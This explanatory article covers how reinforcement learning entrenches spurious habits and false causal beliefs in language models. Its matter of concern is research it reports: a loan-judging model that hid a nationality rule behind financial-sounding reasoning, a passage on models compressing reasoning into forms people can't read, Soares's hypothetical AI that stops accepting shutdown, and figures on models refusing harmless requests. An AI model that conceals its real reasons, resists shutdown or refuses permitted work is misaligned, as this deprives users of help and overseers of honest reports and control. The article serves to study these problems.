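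Oks also calls the goblins a case of *overfitting*, which usually means memorizing training examples instead of learning a general rule. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book distinguishes this from *over-optimization*, in which pursuing an imperfect reward first improves the intended result and then makes it worse. Over-optimization describes the goblins better, because the model learned a general habit that an imperfect reward encouraged.

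Strange habits are common. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence on eight developers' models and found many reports of recurring phrases, but few comparable measurements of the newest models. How common such habits are also depends on the developer's choices. Murray and colleagues used an automated search to find harmless requests that models refused. GPT-5.1 refused all of the search's final examples, compared with 13 percent for Gemini 3 and 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The search was designed to find failures, so these figures don't show how often the models refuse in ordinary use. Still, such large differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that the training method makes any particular habit inevitable. A weaker version of Oks's claim is more convincing: developers who combine many datasets and rewards will keep creating accidental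 correlations, and will discover some of them only after release.

Further training with a correct reward doesn't always remove these habits. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets often paired questions in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, with answers that used a Python program for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run programs, so it sometimes invents their output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the algebra program 50 percent more often and got fewer answers right. It still had this habit after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

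## Reasoning steps that do no work

The programs that Tülu 3 wrote but couldn't run were part of its *chain of thought*, the text a language model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) traces the practice to 2022, when researchers found that models solved simple problems better if asked to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained *reasoning models* to do this without being asked.

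The model is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several answers to a problem, a program checks the final results, and the model becomes more likely to write the answers that were right. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a credit assignment problem in this method, because a single reward at the end is used to train every word of the reasoning. A useless remark in a right answer gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. On average, the credit for useless remarks cancels out, so it shouldn't make them more common.

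### The credit for one word

Let h be everything in front of the model at some point, both the problem and the words it has written so far, and let x be a possible next word. (Models really write in *tokens*, which are often pieces of words.) The network gives every possible next word y a score z(y) and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(x|h) = e^z(x) / Σ e^z(y)

The sum runs over all possible next words. Two averages describe what happens afterward. Q(h,x) is the average final reward if the model writes x after h and then continues as usual. V(h) is the average final reward before it has chosen the next word:

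V(h) = Σ π(y|h) Q(h,y)

Training changes each score in proportion to how much a small increase in that score would raise V(h). An increase in z(x) makes x more likely, at the rate π(x|h)(1 − π(x|h)), and makes each other word y less likely, at the rate π(x|h)π(y|h). Multiplying each change in probability by the reward that follows gives

π(x|h)(1 − π(x|h)) Q(h,x) − Σ π(x|h) π(y|h) Q(h,y)

where this sum leaves out x. Moving the term −π(x|h)² Q(h,x) into the sum completes V(h), so the average update to the score of x is proportional to

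π(x|h) (Q(h,x) − V(h))

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) gives a short proof of the same result. The difference in the brackets is the *advantage* of x, which is how much better than average the outcome is when the model writes x.

Suppose the model writes "Wait" after the text h one time in five, and it gets the problem right 70 percent of the time whether it does or not. Then Q, the success rate after "Wait", and V, the overall success rate from h, are both 0.7, and the average update is zero. If "Wait" led to a confusing detour that cut the success rate to 60 percent, V would be 0.68 and the average update would be 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.68) = −0.016, so training would make the word rarer.

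Nobody knows Q and V exactly, so the training algorithm estimates the update from samples. GRPO, a popular algorithm, takes a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a formula that uses the result as the advantage of every word in the answer. The update therefore raises the probability of "Wait" when it appears in a right answer and lowers it when it appears in a wrong one. If the word makes no difference to the reward, these changes balance over many samples, however much the other words contributed.

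They balance because the model chooses each word by a random draw, and everything that affects the odds of the draw is in h. Among the answers that continue from the same h, only chance decides which ones contain "Wait", much as a coin toss decides which patients in a trial get the drug. In the notation for interventions,

P(right | h, "Wait") = P(right | h, do("Wait"))

Training compares continuations from the same point, where the model is equally close to a solution whether or not it writes a particular word next, such as "Therefore". Someone who reads only the finished answers can't make this comparison. If a model tends to write "Therefore" once it has nearly solved a problem, the word will be more common in right answers even if it contributes nothing.

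### Why useless words stay

Individual updates can change how often a useless phrase appears even when the average update is zero. Suppose four of the eight answers in a group are right, and the phrase appears in four of the eight by chance. This can happen in 70 equally likely ways. In 36 of them, the phrase appears in two right answers and two wrong ones, and training doesn't change its frequency. In 17 it appears more often in right answers, so training makes it more common, and in the other 17 training makes it rarer. Later groups are no more likely to reverse the change than to add to it, so the phrase's frequency drifts.

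This drift closely resembles accidental reinforcement, Skinner's explanation of his pigeons' rituals. In the toy pigeon calculation, a first meal during a turn raised turning from 10 percent of a bird's time to 40 percent. But nine birds in ten would be doing something else when the food came, and their turning would fall to 6.7 percent, so the average over all birds would stay at 10 percent. Chance gives an individual bird a ritual without favoring any particular one, and it can give a model a verbal habit in the same way.

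The effect is stronger in the pigeon, because every meal strengthens some behavior. Under GRPO, when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, each has an advantage of zero. A model that solves a problem every time therefore stops drifting on that problem and keeps whatever useless words it has by then. GRPO's usual formula also penalizes moving away from the starting model, which limits drift but also discourages the model from dropping useless words that the starting model already wrote.

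Habits can also spread from places where they help. A network doesn't learn a separate score for every possible h, so if "Wait" helps with hard problems, training on those will make it more common in easy ones too, just as mentions of goblins spread from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality to other conversations. If the checker looks only at the final result, training doesn't discourage the word where it is merely useless, because a right answer gets full marks even with a 300-word digression.

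The model may also stop trying the alternative. Suppose leaving out a phrase would raise the success rate by ten percentage points. If the model leaves it out half the time, responses without the phrase succeed 0.05 more often than average, so the average update toward leaving it out is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If the model leaves it out one time in 1,000, the update is about 0.0001, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses will include one without the phrase. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) describes a process that makes this worse. When training lowers the score of a word that led to failure, the other words gain in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most and rare alternatives gain almost nothing.

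### Rewards from a coin toss

If the reward is random, every word is useless because Q(h,x) always equals V(h), so by the formula above, training should produce only drift. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized for mathematics. Each answer had a 50 percent chance of a reward, regardless of its content. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 percent, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards.

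Shao and colleagues, who develop their explanation further in a 2026 revision, attribute the improvement to a detail of GRPO that the formula leaves out. To keep training stable, GRPO stops rewarding an increase in a word's probability beyond a certain ratio. Suppose the limit is 20 percent. A word with a probability of 1 percent can then rise only to 1.2 percent in one round. A word at 90 percent would have a ceiling of 108 percent, which it can never reach, so the limit doesn't restrain it. The gains and losses from random rewards therefore no longer cancel, and words that were already common gain probability overall. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed, which is what drift would produce.

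The habit that grew in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without any means of running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65 percent to more than 90 percent. For this model the habit was useful, as Shao and colleagues showed by forcing several models to begin their answers with a sentence announcing that they would use Python:

| Model | Usual accuracy | Accuracy when forced to begin with Python |
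|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |

Random rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. If Shao and colleagues are right about the cause, GRPO can strengthen a common habit without any evidence that it helps, and would strengthen a useless habit as much as a useful one.

The cause is still disputed, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B, so training may have helped it recall answers. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other is that something about stronger models lets them benefit, since the bias from GRPO's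 limit is too small to matter and some models outside the Qwen family also improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm.

The results on the newest problems support the skeptics. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, so the model probably didn't become much better at mathematics. The evidence that it wrote code more often is stronger, because Shao and colleagues counted this directly, but it comes from one family of models.

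### Loans for Canadians

A model can also learn to do without its reasoning. Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to judge loan applications. The model had to write its reasoning before recommending approval or rejection. Training rewarded it for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans, a rule the instructions didn't mention. After training, the model followed the rule on 99.5 percent of 2,000 new applications.

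The model never gave nationality as a reason. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model called this a minor concern and recommended approval when the applicant was Canadian, but cited financial strain and a high risk of default when he was American.

Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, compares such reasoning to a vestigial organ. It accompanied reward during training, so training reinforced it, but the finished model no longer needs it. He predicted that the model would give similar answers if it had to answer at once, and Arditi ran the test:

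| Condition | Recommendations that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| With reasoning | 99.5% |
| Immediate answer, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Immediate answer, instructions that asked only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar situation. He is probably partly right. The two sets of instructions gave the model the same facts about each applicant, yet the results differ by 7.7 points, so the format matters. But half the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would score 50 percent, and the immediate answers kept only about half to two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing.

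An earlier test by Arditi and colleagues is better evidence of how the reasoning affected the recommendation. They took 1,200 answers in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, left the reasoning unchanged, and had the model make its recommendation again. If the reasoning had no influence, nearly all the recommendations should have flipped. About 85 percent stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the reasoning. Phrases such as "minor concern" conveyed information about the applicant's nationality that affected the recommendation, although a reader would take them for a judgment about money.

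Biddulph raises this possibility in a footnote, saying that a model could leave an indicator in its text and read it back later. He regards that as internal reasoning with extra steps. That fairly describes how the model reached its decision, which the stated reasons don't explain. But a step isn't vestigial if swapping it changes the decision. The model seems to have learned two routes from nationality to recommendation, a strong one through the text and a weaker one that bypasses it.

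The theory of vestigial reasoning may fit other models better. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained several models on grade-school mathematics, common-sense questions and multiple-choice questions about code. The reasoning grew longer as accuracy improved, reached a peak and then became shorter. By the end of training, the models did about as well with reasoning turned off. Reasoning had helped them learn tasks that they could later do without it. However, performance on other tasks began to fall once the reasoning started to shrink.

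Because a model samples its words at random, text that correlates with success from the same starting point usually contributes to that success at the time. This qualifies Biddulph's account, which stresses that training rewards text that merely correlates with success. Much of the text that looks pointless in a finished model may once have been useful, in which case it was never superstitious.

### A price on words

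In the comments on Biddulph's post, one reader expected surplus reasoning to mostly disappear if training penalized length, and Biddulph agreed that it probably would. The formula for the update supports them. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 of a reward per word and a useless detour takes 50 words, so starting the detour earns 0.05 less than skipping it. If the model takes the detour half the time, the average update is 0.5 × (−0.025) = −0.0125, compared with zero without the penalty. But if the model takes it 999 times in 1,000, the update is only about −0.00005, so a penalty works best if it is introduced before the detour becomes a habit.

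Choosing the size of the per-word penalty is difficult too. At 0.001 a word, a 50-word check that raises the chance of a right answer by two percentage points loses more reward than it gains, so training would remove it along with the digressions. Biddulph worries more that models would learn to pack their reasoning into fewer words in ways that people can't read. He expects that a penalty in the loan experiment would eventually leave no reasoning at all. The actual training encouraged reasoning, since the model earned up to half a point out of three for putting its reasoning and recommendation in the right format.

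Readers can't reliably tell whether a reasoning step affects a model's answer by checking whether it makes sense, since a sensible step may have no effect and an odd one may be essential. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the written words improve answers by carrying intermediate results from one step of the model's computation to the next, which they can do without having their usual English meaning. Quanta Magazine mentions a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

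### Cutting and altering steps

Changing a reasoning step is the direct way to find out whether it matters. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each word and made the model answer from what was left. If the model was already likely to give its final answer after the first few words, the rest of the reasoning made little difference. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19 of them, the answers depended less on the reasoning after training than before, and on 18 they hardly depended on it by the end of training.

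Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer directly on puzzles where its reasoning had ended up both unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to follow. It did as well or better without the reasoning. But on puzzles where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, the answers reliably came to depend more on the reasoning, as one would expect if models use written reasoning when they can't solve the problem without it. Yu and colleagues also increased this dependence by rewarding it, without reducing accuracy.

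In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in individual reasoning steps and measured how much this altered the model's confidence in its original answer. They tested each step twice. In the first test they left the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was necessary. In the second they also changed the numbers in the earlier steps, to see whether the step could lead to the answer without their support. A step's score is the average size of the two effects. For example, if changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 90 to 88 percent in the first test and from 40 to 30 percent in the second, its score is (0.02 + 0.10)/2 = 0.06.

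On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by the open model Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. About a third of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a much larger open model, scored that low. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, and in some the model appeared to check its work.

Zhao and colleagues then deleted steps from another model's reasoning and had it answer from the remaining steps. The model kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined its performance. The second result is some of the best evidence that at least some of the reasoning matters.

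The first result doesn't prove that the deleted steps were useless. The model wrote the remaining steps with the deleted ones in view, so a deleted step could still have helped it produce a later one. A better test is whether a model can learn to write only the shorter version. Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 shortened examples. On new problems of the same kind, the average length of its reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488 while its accuracy stayed at 88 percent, so at least a third of what it used to write was unnecessary.

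Studies disagree about which reasoning steps are useful. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps mattered more on average. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found the opposite in other models and tasks, where steps in roughly the last fifth of the reasoning usually had little effect or interfered with a right answer. A rule that always cut the beginning or the end could therefore remove useful steps.

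### Second thoughts

Reasoning models have a well-known habit of breaking off with "Wait" or "Actually" and trying something else. This *backtracking* looks like error correction, and many researchers have assumed that reinforcement learning improves reasoning partly by encouraging it.

*Backtracking is Decorative* (2026) tested this assumption by intervening inside the models. The internal signal that leads a model to change course appears before the word that announces the change, and the researchers could remove that signal. Removing it roughly halved the rate of backtracking, but the models got just as many answers right. This held for several families of models, in mathematics and in other subjects. In the one model the researchers examined in detail, most of the mechanism for backtracking existed before reinforcement learning.

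*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar surplus of reasoning steps in three models with 32 billion parameters. In about 87 percent of their attempts, the models considered only one answer but proposed it about eight times. Adjusting an internal signal of confidence could remove about four proposals or add nearly five, with little effect on accuracy.

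Both experiments show that models backtrack more than they need to, but not that all backtracking is useless. Half of it remained after the first intervention, and that half may have included the cases where it helped. If a model had learned that writing "Wait" prevents a wrong answer in one attempt in 50, it might write the word in the other 49 as well, because nothing in its training penalized the extra uses.

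d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for sudden insights in more than a million chains of thought. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and saved copies along the way, then had GPT-4o mark every place where a model dropped one approach for a different one. Such changes occurred in only 6.31 percent of attempts and didn't become more helpful as training went on. In mathematics, attempts that included one were much less likely to succeed:

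| Model and task | Accuracy without a change of approach | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 9.6% | 20.1% |

These figures are correlations, and the low ones for mathematics don't show that changing course does harm. Models change course more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the smallest model's gap in mathematics shrank from 18 points to 8, and the advantage in crosswords was no longer distinguishable from chance. Two attempts at the same problem can still differ before either changes course, since a change is more warranted after a mistake. "Wait" may therefore be a sign of an earlier mistake rather than the cause of a wrong answer.

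Their intervention had the opposite result. After a model had answered, they prompted it to reconsider and answer again. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Accuracy on crosswords rose by less than half a point. The comparison is with a single first attempt, so some of the gain may come from having a second try rather than from the request to reconsider. The result still shows that extra reasoning can help a model that seldom benefits from changing its approach unprompted.

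Some models do seem to correct themselves. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. In 32 percent of cases, the model settled on one answer to a multiple-choice question and later switched to another. Its accuracy was 34 percent higher in those cases, and the answer it abandoned was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question. The link between switching and accuracy is again a correlation, but the switching is hard to dismiss as a verbal habit because the model wasn't writing any words.

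Most of these experiments used small or open models. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that weaknesses found in such models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. In May 2026, a reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Outsiders can't delete or alter steps in that model's reasoning to see which ones it needed, because OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought. Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't release the original text of their models' reasoning either.

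## How often the training of advanced AI would correct false causal beliefs

In most of the cases so far, a causal error lasted until the relevant variable changed. A well-known argument that advanced AI will be dangerous assumes that such changes will happen often enough to correct an AI's beliefs, but not its values.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes, and training then repairs the belief or the faulty process that produced it. But if a wrong goal leads to the rewarded behavior in every situation that training covers, no prediction fails and nothing causes training to replace the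 goal. There is also roughly one right answer to what the world is like, whereas a mind can coherently pursue any of countless goals. Yudkowsky concludes that once an AI's capabilities extend far beyond its training, its good behavior will not extend as far. He cites human evolution as a precedent. It selected only for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who can land on the Moon but who don't make leaving descendants their overriding goal.

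His colleague Nate Soares developed the idea in the same year in *A central AI alignment problem*. It compares capability to a well that many kinds of training lead into, because they all teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. Soares calls the AI's goal a "free parameter" because those lessons don't determine it. He imagines a company that trains an AI to accept being shut down and to stop convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. When the AI's abilities suddenly grow, he expects it to keep avoiding this self-deception, because accurate beliefs serve any goal, but to stop accepting shutdown.

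Reality didn't correct the pigeons, the Babylonian accusers or KataGo very quickly, so the half of the argument about beliefs needs checking too.

### What a correction requires

Training corrects a false causal belief only if the misleading correlation breaks, the resulting error lowers the learner's training score, and training can trace the lower score to the belief. The weather diary example doesn't meet the first condition, because the needle was never low without a front.

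Even when a correlation breaks, a false causal belief may barely reduce an agent's success. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a formula for how much success an agent loses by betting on the wrong side of a question. An agent that always picks an option with a 49 percent chance of success over one with a 51 percent chance loses only 4 percent of the success it could have had. If the chances are 10 and 90 percent, it loses 89 percent. Training therefore puts heavy pressure on agents to correct errors about large effects, but hardly any to correct errors about small ones.

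The harm from a false belief is hard to trace when many decisions lead to one result. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 changes to a program and the program then fails its tests. Blaming one belief requires knowing whether the tests would have passed if the agent had believed something else. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish seeing, doing and imagining, and this question belongs to imagining, as does asking whether hard braking prevented an accident. Nayebi proves that even knowing exactly how likely each outcome is after each action doesn't generally answer such questions. Reinforcement learning gets around the problem by comparing attempts at the same task, so it needs many of them.

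### Eleven experiments or a thousand

An experimenter who can randomize any number of variables at once needs few experiments to find out which variables directly affect which others. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012, dating from 2005) shows that about log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough for N variables, and that in the worst case that many are needed.

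One way to design the experiments is to label eight variables with the binary numbers 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and the third every variable whose third digit is 1. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for each pair of variables, at least one experiment randomizes one and leaves the other free to respond. Variable 111 is randomized in all three, which would hide any influence on it, so the fourth experiment observes all eight variables without randomizing any.

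*N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (2004) proves that the number rises to N − 1 when each experiment can randomize only one variable. For 1,024 variables, that means 1,023 experiments instead of 11. If each experiment can randomize up to 32 variables, the number is 111.

Even N − 1 experiments is far fewer than it could take to test every pair of variables while holding all the others fixed. Eberhardt and colleagues calculate that this older method could take at least 295,245 experiments for ten genes with three levels of activity each, while theirs takes nine.

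Both theorems assume perfect data, so each "experiment" stands for an unlimited number of observations. They also assume that there are no feedback loops or hidden common causes, and that every variable can be randomized. With hidden common causes, more than N − 1 experiments are generally necessary, and the 2004 paper gives no upper limit on the number.

Someone also has to know what the variables are, which is hard when a network receives only pixels or words. Still, the theorems show that varying many things at once is efficient. A program that independently randomizes the colors, enemies and obstacles in the game levels it generates uses something like the binary design. But it reveals nothing about anything it leaves fixed, such as the position of CoinRun's coin.

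### What competence implies about beliefs

Other theorems show what an agent must know if it performs well. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that must make good decisions after somebody has intervened in its environment. The agent is told what the intervention was but can't practice under the new conditions. The paper proves that if the agent's decisions stay close to the best possible across a large enough set of interventions, the agent must have learned an approximately correct causal model.

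The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a person must decide whether to take an umbrella without looking outside, and wants one only if a storm is more likely than not. They are told that someone will cause a weather front with probability p and otherwise prevent one. If storms follow 80 percent of fronts and never occur without one, the chance of a storm is 0.8p, so the person should take the umbrella once p exceeds 0.625. An observer who sees the person's decision change at 0.625 can infer that storms follow 80 percent of fronts.

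Now suppose the announcement says that someone will force the barometer's needle down with probability p and up otherwise. The chance of a storm is 24 percent whatever p is, so a householder who understands barometers never takes the umbrella. One who thinks the needle causes storms mistakenly takes it whenever p exceeds 0.625. The householder needs correct causal beliefs to choose correctly after every such announcement.

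For a nearly optimal agent, the error in the causal model is roughly proportional to the agent's *regret*, the difference between its result and the best possible one. Weak causal links may escape detection. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

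The theorem doesn't show that training produces such agents. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data are consistent with several causal models, an agent can't learn from them which model is right, and so can't become robust in this sense. A developer who sees an agent cope with every intervention can conclude that its causal beliefs are good, but can't conclude that an agent will cope because it has had a lot of training.

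They also prove that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for any goal that depends on the variables in the model. This supports the argument about values, since an accurate causal model is compatible with any of these goals.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that can achieve many different goals in one environment. Imagine offering an agent two ways to succeed: press a button n times and have a light come on at most k times, or press it n times and have the light come on more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches from one to the other shows how often it expects the light to come on. If P is the true probability of an outcome, n the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in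 the probability implied by its choices is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent that handles goals of 51 steps as well as possible, this limits the error to 0.1 when the true probability is 0.5. When the true probability is 0.01, the limit is 0.02, so the agent could still act as if the event never happened without contradicting the theorem. Guaranteeing an estimate within half of the true value requires goals of at least 9 steps for an event with a probability of 0.5, and at least 793 for one with a probability of 0.01.

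The result does not apply to agents that care only about the next moment, because such an agent can always make the best choice without its choices revealing how likely each outcome is. Richens and colleagues also note that an agent can pursue every goal well without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. It might predict perfectly what the barometer and the weather will do after each of its own actions, and still be wrong about what would happen if someone else moved the needle.

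Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that act partly at random or can't see everything, though the model can be recovered less precisely from a random agent's choices. Nayebi's theorems assume good performance only on average, which is more realistic but leaves more room for error, because an agent with an average loss of 1 percent could still fail completely on one test in a hundred. He adds that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions that don't matter for its goals.

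### Waiting for an exception

A simple calculation shows how long it can take to meet an exception by chance. Suppose a misleading correlation breaks in a fraction ε of training episodes, independently of one another. The chance that it never breaks in n episodes is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn)

If a correlation breaks with a small probability ε in each episode, independently of the others, training needs about 3/ε episodes to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one exception. That is about 300 episodes if the correlation breaks once in 100 episodes on average, and about 3 million if it breaks once in a million.

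These numbers are large but feasible for systems that practice at high speed, but they cover only the first condition. If one exception in ten lowers the learner's reward, and training can trace the loss to its cause in one in ten of those cases, the required number is 100 times larger. One exception is also rarely enough to change a neural network. Randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of CoinRun's levels worked well, but that 2 percent was 2,000 levels.

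The assumption that episodes are independent matters more than any of the factors above. In CoinRun's original levels, for example, one design decision fixed the coin's position, so all the levels together provided only one independent sample of where a coin could be. If only one environment in 100 breaks a correlation, a developer needs about 300 different environments to have a 95 percent chance of including an exception. Running more episodes in the same ten environments would not improve that chance.

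### What each stage of training varies

Developers of advanced AI train a model in several stages, and different things vary in each.

| Stage | What varies | What usually doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | Subjects, writers, other people's experiments | Errors that most writers share |
| Demonstrations | Whatever the experts happened to do | Situations the experts never got into |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's actions and whatever the builders randomize | The rest of the environment |
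| Deployment | Users, tasks and software | The number of attempts, which is usually one |
| Researchers' experiments | Any variable a researcher thinks of | Variables nobody suspects |

Pretraining corrects the model at every word, and text records many experiments that people have already done. But the corrections are to the model's predictions of what people write. If nearly every text from Babylon treats the river as a fair judge, a model that expects Babylonian writers to doubt this will predict their texts less accurately. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about human ratings. People make predictable errors, so the best predictor of their answers will predict those errors too. A model can learn both what people believe and what is true, but pretraining favors learning the truth only where it helps the model predict text.

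Demonstrations correct fewer false causal beliefs because competent people avoid the situations that would reveal a learner's mistakes. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports that adding interventions to demonstrations helped models handle more agents than they had seen in training. Learning a robust causal model was "practically intractable" when the models had only raw, correlated sensor readings and few interventions.

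In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own actions, but developers decide what else varies in its environment. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) observes that developers typically train language agents in a few fixed environments, and that performance often collapses when the rules change. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the other three. In their early experiments, scores rose in the training environment and fell in the others.

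Adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to the descriptions the model read during training improved its performance in other environments. Because these details vary independently of the task, adding them should reduce causal confusion. Resemblance between the training environment and the new one mattered less. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared the model for a simulated science laboratory better than training in a simulated household did. The falling scores are not a clean measure of false beliefs, though, because a model may forget one skill while it learns another.

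Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a clearer test in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They kept the tasks the same and changed the *harness*, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages its memory. They made three versions of each of five components, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses, and chose 18 in which every pairing of versions from two different components appears equally often. Any two components have nine such pairings, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine. A theorem also requires at least 11, so 18 is the smallest possible number. As in the binary design, each harness tests several variations at once.

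The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by a model with 30 billion parameters:

| Training | Original harness | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 varied harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Varied training almost eliminated the performance loss on unseen combinations of components the model had met in training, and it barely reduced performance on the original harness. The gain was only 3.6 points on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which did not reuse those components. So the model had stopped relying on the features that Bai and colleagues varied, but had learned less about handling new ones.

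The choice of harnesses also mattered. With a smaller model, training on just three harnesses that together included every version of every component gave most of the improvement. Training on the 18 chosen harnesses worked better than training on 18 picked at random, and better than training on all 243 for the same total amount.

Training on more kinds of problem also helps. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of reasoning problem and tested them on 50 other kinds. Models trained on more kinds did better. Training one model on 400 kinds raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing its original training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing power.

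Their program also makes a problem harder once the model solves 90 percent of its current hardest version. This addresses the second condition, since a model that always succeeds is not penalized for the false beliefs it still has. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) similarly found that 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds improved a model's mathematics more than 25,000 real programming problems did.

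If the 400 kinds of problem were independent, they would have a 95 percent chance of containing an exception to any given correlation that fails in at least 0.75 percent of such problems. They aren't fully independent, because a program can reliably check the answer in all of them. Training on them can't teach a model what happens when the checker is wrong or the damage appears a year later.

Deployment has the variety that built environments lack. A service with a million conversations a day would meet an exception that occurs once in 100,000 conversations about ten times daily. But Liu and colleagues note that data from deployed models mostly contain a single attempt at each task, made by an older version of the model than the one being trained. Without other attempts at the same task to compare, it is hard to tell which decision caused a failure. Developers can recreate the situation as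 a training environment, much as KataGo's developer added positions from lost games, but simulations are expensive, and private businesses may not let developers copy their systems.

Researchers can deliberately create exceptions to a misleading correlation. They have moved cameras, switched the nationality on loan applications and deleted steps from a model's reasoning. One well-chosen experiment can reveal more than a million ordinary episodes can. But someone must first suspect that the model relies on the variable being changed, and the model improves only if developers then train it on the result.

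### When a model stops trying alternatives

Reinforcement learning can also remove the variation it relies on. Rewarding a successful choice makes the model choose it more often, which leaves fewer chances to discover that another choice is better. Researchers measure this variation by the *entropy* of the model's choices, which is zero when the model always makes the same choice and rises as the alternatives become more likely.

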